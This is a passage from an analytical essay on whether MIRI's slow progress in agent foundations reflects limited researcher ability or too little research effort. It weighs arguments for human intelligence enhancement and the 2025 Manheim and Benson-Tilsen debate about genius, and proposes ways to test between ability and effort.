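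### Which reasons depend on MIRI's record

Ben Pace said he had come to consider human enhancement far more important because he was pessimistic about the technical problems, partly due to the pace of agent foundations. The commenter who was happier with that pace also wanted to enhance people first, and called this the best move even if things looked less grim. So people can favour enhancement without thinking that the researchers did badly.

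Yudkowsky and Soares mention that researchers have made very little progress, but their alchemy argument is about reliability. In the argument from slow progress, ability means how much progress a researcher makes on a problem in a year. A slow researcher may still know exactly which of her ideas have failed, so MIRI's slow pace is poor evidence of unreliability, the weakness that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

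The record on reliability is mixed. MIRI's founders spent about three years trying to speed up AI development because of an assumption that Yudkowsky later rejected completely. Orthogonal's forecast of significant progress within "months to years" now looks too optimistic. But Soares predicted fairly well how reviewers would receive MIRI's papers, and he said publicly that the 2017 programme had largely failed.

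A group can also be more reliable than its members. Suppose a proposed solution has a 20% chance of being right, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting any flaw. Five independent reviewers would all miss a flaw only 3% of the time, so a solution that passes all five has an 89% chance of being right. With ten reviewers, the chance is 99.6%. But if every reviewer shares the proposer's blind spot, the chance stays at 20%. Some of the reliability that Yudkowsky and Soares want from enhancement could come from adding people with different assumptions, though nobody knows how independent those people would be.

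Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on MIRI's agent foundations team and now works on enhancement, gives a longer list of reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). One is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be quite a coincidence if the present level were the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. He also expects good outcomes to take more understanding than bad ones, just as healing someone with a knife takes more knowledge than injuring them. When people get only one try, they can't learn by trial and error, so they need good theory and foresight.

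These arguments show at most that more ability would help. That is much weaker than claiming the existing researchers had too little, since more funding and time would presumably help too.

Benson-Tilsen's other reasons depend more on the record. He defers to Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on how to reduce the risk. If Yudkowsky's view comes partly from his experience at MIRI, counting both the view and the experience means counting the same evidence twice. Benson-Tilsen also argues that nobody knows how to align advanced AI because nobody has the right ideas, and that getting ideas takes brainpower. But a field can also lack ideas because hardly anyone is looking for them. He includes curing cancer in his list of things nobody knows how to do, but a shortage of researchers is a much less plausible explanation there.

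| Reason for enhancement | Does it depend on the record? | Does the small effort weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have made little progress | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has the right ideas yet | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky recommends it | Perhaps partly | To the same extent |
| The first critical try has to succeed | No | No |
| Scientists misjudge their own theories | No, it comes from the history of science | No |
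| The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best | No | No |
| Smarter people could also help with treaties and medicine | No | No |

Soares has another reason to favor enhancement that doesn't depend on the record. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, he proposed that researchers pursue enhancement instead of building artificial general intelligence from scratch, partly because regulators could more easily judge whether enhancement had succeeded. Soares may also be less certain than Yudkowsky that alignment is extremely difficult. In the comments, someone who appeared to speak for MIRI noted that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly said so.

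Benson-Tilsen's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists the extreme technical difficulty of alignment among its background assumptions. That is a reasonable way to limit the scope of an essay about the risks of enhancement, but it means the essay can't be evidence that alignment is that difficult.

### The 2025 exchange on genius

The discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay also covered whether MIRI's researchers were good enough. David Manheim, who has written a series on modelling risks from transformative AI, thought the best agent foundations work came from a very small group of very smart people who were not geniuses at the level the problem arguably needs. He wrote that substantial progress on deep technical problems typically comes from people whose ability appears only a few times in a generation, from large groups, or, usually, from both. He concluded that, because agent foundations had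 neither, humanity had not managed even a "half-assed semi-serious attempt".

Benson-Tilsen replied that it was "just incorrect", given the public record, to say that Scott Garrabrant isn't a genius. He also considered Sam Eisenstat a genius and, with less confidence, Jessica Taylor. By a genius he meant someone who produces deep, new insights into important and difficult questions, such as Garrabrant's logical induction. His evidence about Eisenstat came mostly from private conversations, which outsiders can't check. He guessed that Eisenstat was more than 150 Elo points better than himself at mathematics. In chess, a 150-point lead means an expected score of about 70%. Mathematicians don't have Elo ratings, so the number only expresses his opinion of a former colleague.

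Manheim then explained that he had meant no more than half a dozen living people, each of whom had created or materially advanced an entire field. His standard was mathematicians like Terence Tao and William Thurston. Manheim said he couldn't tell the difference between Garrabrant and Tao by talking to them, but that Garrabrant could, and had described it as clearly qualitative.

Once they had clarified what they meant by the word, the two agreed on most things. Manheim thought that another dozen people of Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities would be comparable to fields that have made significant progress in a decade, though he noted that some fields don't progress even then. That would be 144 people, or 1,440 researcher-years over ten years, about 15 times the narrow count. Benson-Tilsen was more pessimistic. He thought it plausible that no group of people alive today could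 solve the problem, and that it would take many hundreds of geniuses by Manheim's standard, though he admitted he had made up the "hundreds". By the problem, he meant understanding minds deeply and comprehensively, which he considered much harder than anything humanity has done.

Neither Manheim nor Benson-Tilsen inferred low ability from slow progress. Manheim compared the researchers with famous mathematicians, and Benson-Tilsen judged the difficulty by the subject matter. Manheim's view makes the lack of a solution almost uninformative, because he wouldn't expect a small group without a mathematician like Terence Tao to solve a deep problem.

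They disagreed, though, about what Garrabrant's talent had achieved. Benson-Tilsen called logical induction a genius technical insight but doubted that it was worth more to alignment than "random philosophy". In an older comment, posted as TsviBT, he had called it "a large step forward". He may have changed his mind, or meant a step forward in the theory of reasoning. Manheim thought the later verdict unfairly changed the standard, since Garrabrant had worked on problems that the field originally considered critical. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the team had plenty of talent but used some of it on the wrong questions, and more talented people could make the same mistake.

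Genius and numbers, which Manheim treated as separate factors, are related because a small field is less likely to contain a genius. Suppose one researcher in a hundred is a hundred times as productive as the others. A randomly chosen group of 15 has a 14% chance of including such a person, while a group of 150 has a 78% chance. Most small fields would then seem to lack ability, and in a sense they would, but hiring more people from the same pool would often fix this. MIRI didn't recruit at random, so its chances may have been better. But it also wanted people who shared its research taste, which may have ruled out some of the strongest candidates.

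### Evidence that could separate ability from effort

As the simple models showed, the lack of a solution could be due to too little ability or too little effort, and we can't tell which from that fact alone. Better kinds of evidence exist, but agent foundations has very little of any of them.

If ability matters a lot, the most able people should progress much faster than their colleagues on the same problems. Garrabrant helped produce three of the field's four main results up to 2021. If we divide the credit for each result equally among its authors, he gets 0.2 for logical induction, 0.5 for *Embedded Agency* and 1 for finite factored sets. That makes 1.7 results in about six years, while everyone else on the narrow count produced 2.3 in about 34 researcher-years. His rate was roughly four times theirs.

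This is suggestive, but it depends on a very short list. Without finite factored sets, the ratio falls below two. The researchers also worked on different problems, so some of the gap may be because some problems were more tractable. A proper comparison would need several people to work on the same question independently, and MIRI never organised its research that way.

Eminent outsiders could provide a better test, but few have made a sustained attempt. Manheim suspected that Scott Aaronson might meet his high standard, but noted that Aaronson says he has not really tried to work on agent foundations. The professors who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 judged existing work rather than spending a year on the open problems. Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, have worked on parts of the field and helped produce partial results and conjectures.

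Pace was less impressed by outsiders. He thought that when leading AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever discussed the core problems of alignment, they either failed to engage with them or became very confident of a solution while missing obvious things. If he is right, success in machine learning doesn't guarantee ability at this kind of work. But he was judging by how they talked about the problems, and he already believed that most people avoid them. The AI models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 are a new kind of outsider, but those problems were stated exactly.

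Studies of scientific output give some evidence of how much individuals differ. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. A common explanation is that research takes several skills whose effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such skills would then produce about 26 times as much. This helps the case for enhancement, since modest improvements in many skills could have a very large combined effect.

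But productive scientists also tend to have more assistants, money and time, so paper counts reflect both ability and effort, as MIRI's record does. They also measure quantity rather than quality. They are an especially bad measure of MIRI's researchers because MIRI kept much of its work private from 2017.

A much better test would be to pay ten outstanding mathematicians to work on agent foundations for a year each, which could be done fairly cheaply. At MIRI's 2020 cost of $340,000 per researcher, it would take $3.4 million, less than half of what MIRI spent that year. Even if they were ten times as able as the existing researchers, they would have only a 10% chance of solving a problem that needs 1,000 ordinary researcher-years, so the test should measure something other than whether they solve it.

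Partial results would be more informative. The field has produced about one main result every ten researcher-years, so people of ordinary ability for the field should produce about one in this experiment, and people ten times as able should produce about ten. If results arrive at random, the chance of at least four is 2% for the first group and 99% for the second. The experiment would still need judges who could agree on what counts as a main result, and newcomers would spend part of the year learning the subject. It would also test only people who already exist, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem may need someone more able than Einstein.

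### Why the objection doesn't vindicate the researchers

If 95 researcher-years were too few for almost anyone to succeed, they were also too few to show that these researchers would have succeeded with more time. The commenter who guessed that there had been only 10 to 20 original lines of attack was right not to rule out people solving alignment without enhancement, but the small number of attempts doesn't make this likely.

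The record even makes it somewhat more likely that the researchers have low ability. In the earlier example with two levels of ability and two of difficulty, a group that had failed for a hundred years would have about a 49% chance of success if it worked for another 950. It would have exactly the same chance if its members became ten times as able and worked for another 95. The record therefore can't help anyone choose between hiring and enhancement.

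That choice depends on practical questions. Organisations can hire people within months, but Soares doubts that extra alignment researchers speed one another up. Enhancement could avoid that problem by making each researcher faster. Benson-Tilsen considers reproductive genetic technology the most feasible route to strong enhancement, but the first people to benefit would need at least 20 years to grow up and train. The median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence, so they could hardly rely on that method without a long halt to AI development.

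Some people at MIRI may once have had better reason to treat the record as a test of ability. One commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, recalled that MIRI had planned for years to build a Friendly AI with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. Another asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Anyone who expected a handful of people to be enough should have changed their mind a good deal when they weren't.

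Yudkowsky and Soares no longer expect a handful of researchers to be enough, even with enhancement. They wrote that a solution might be possible if a large number of enhanced researchers had years or decades to work on it. They gave no figures, but 100 people working for 20 years would be 2,000 researcher-years, about 21 times the narrow count, and those people would be more able than anyone alive. If the problem needs that much work, MIRI's team of about four would have failed even if every member had been as able as Einstein.
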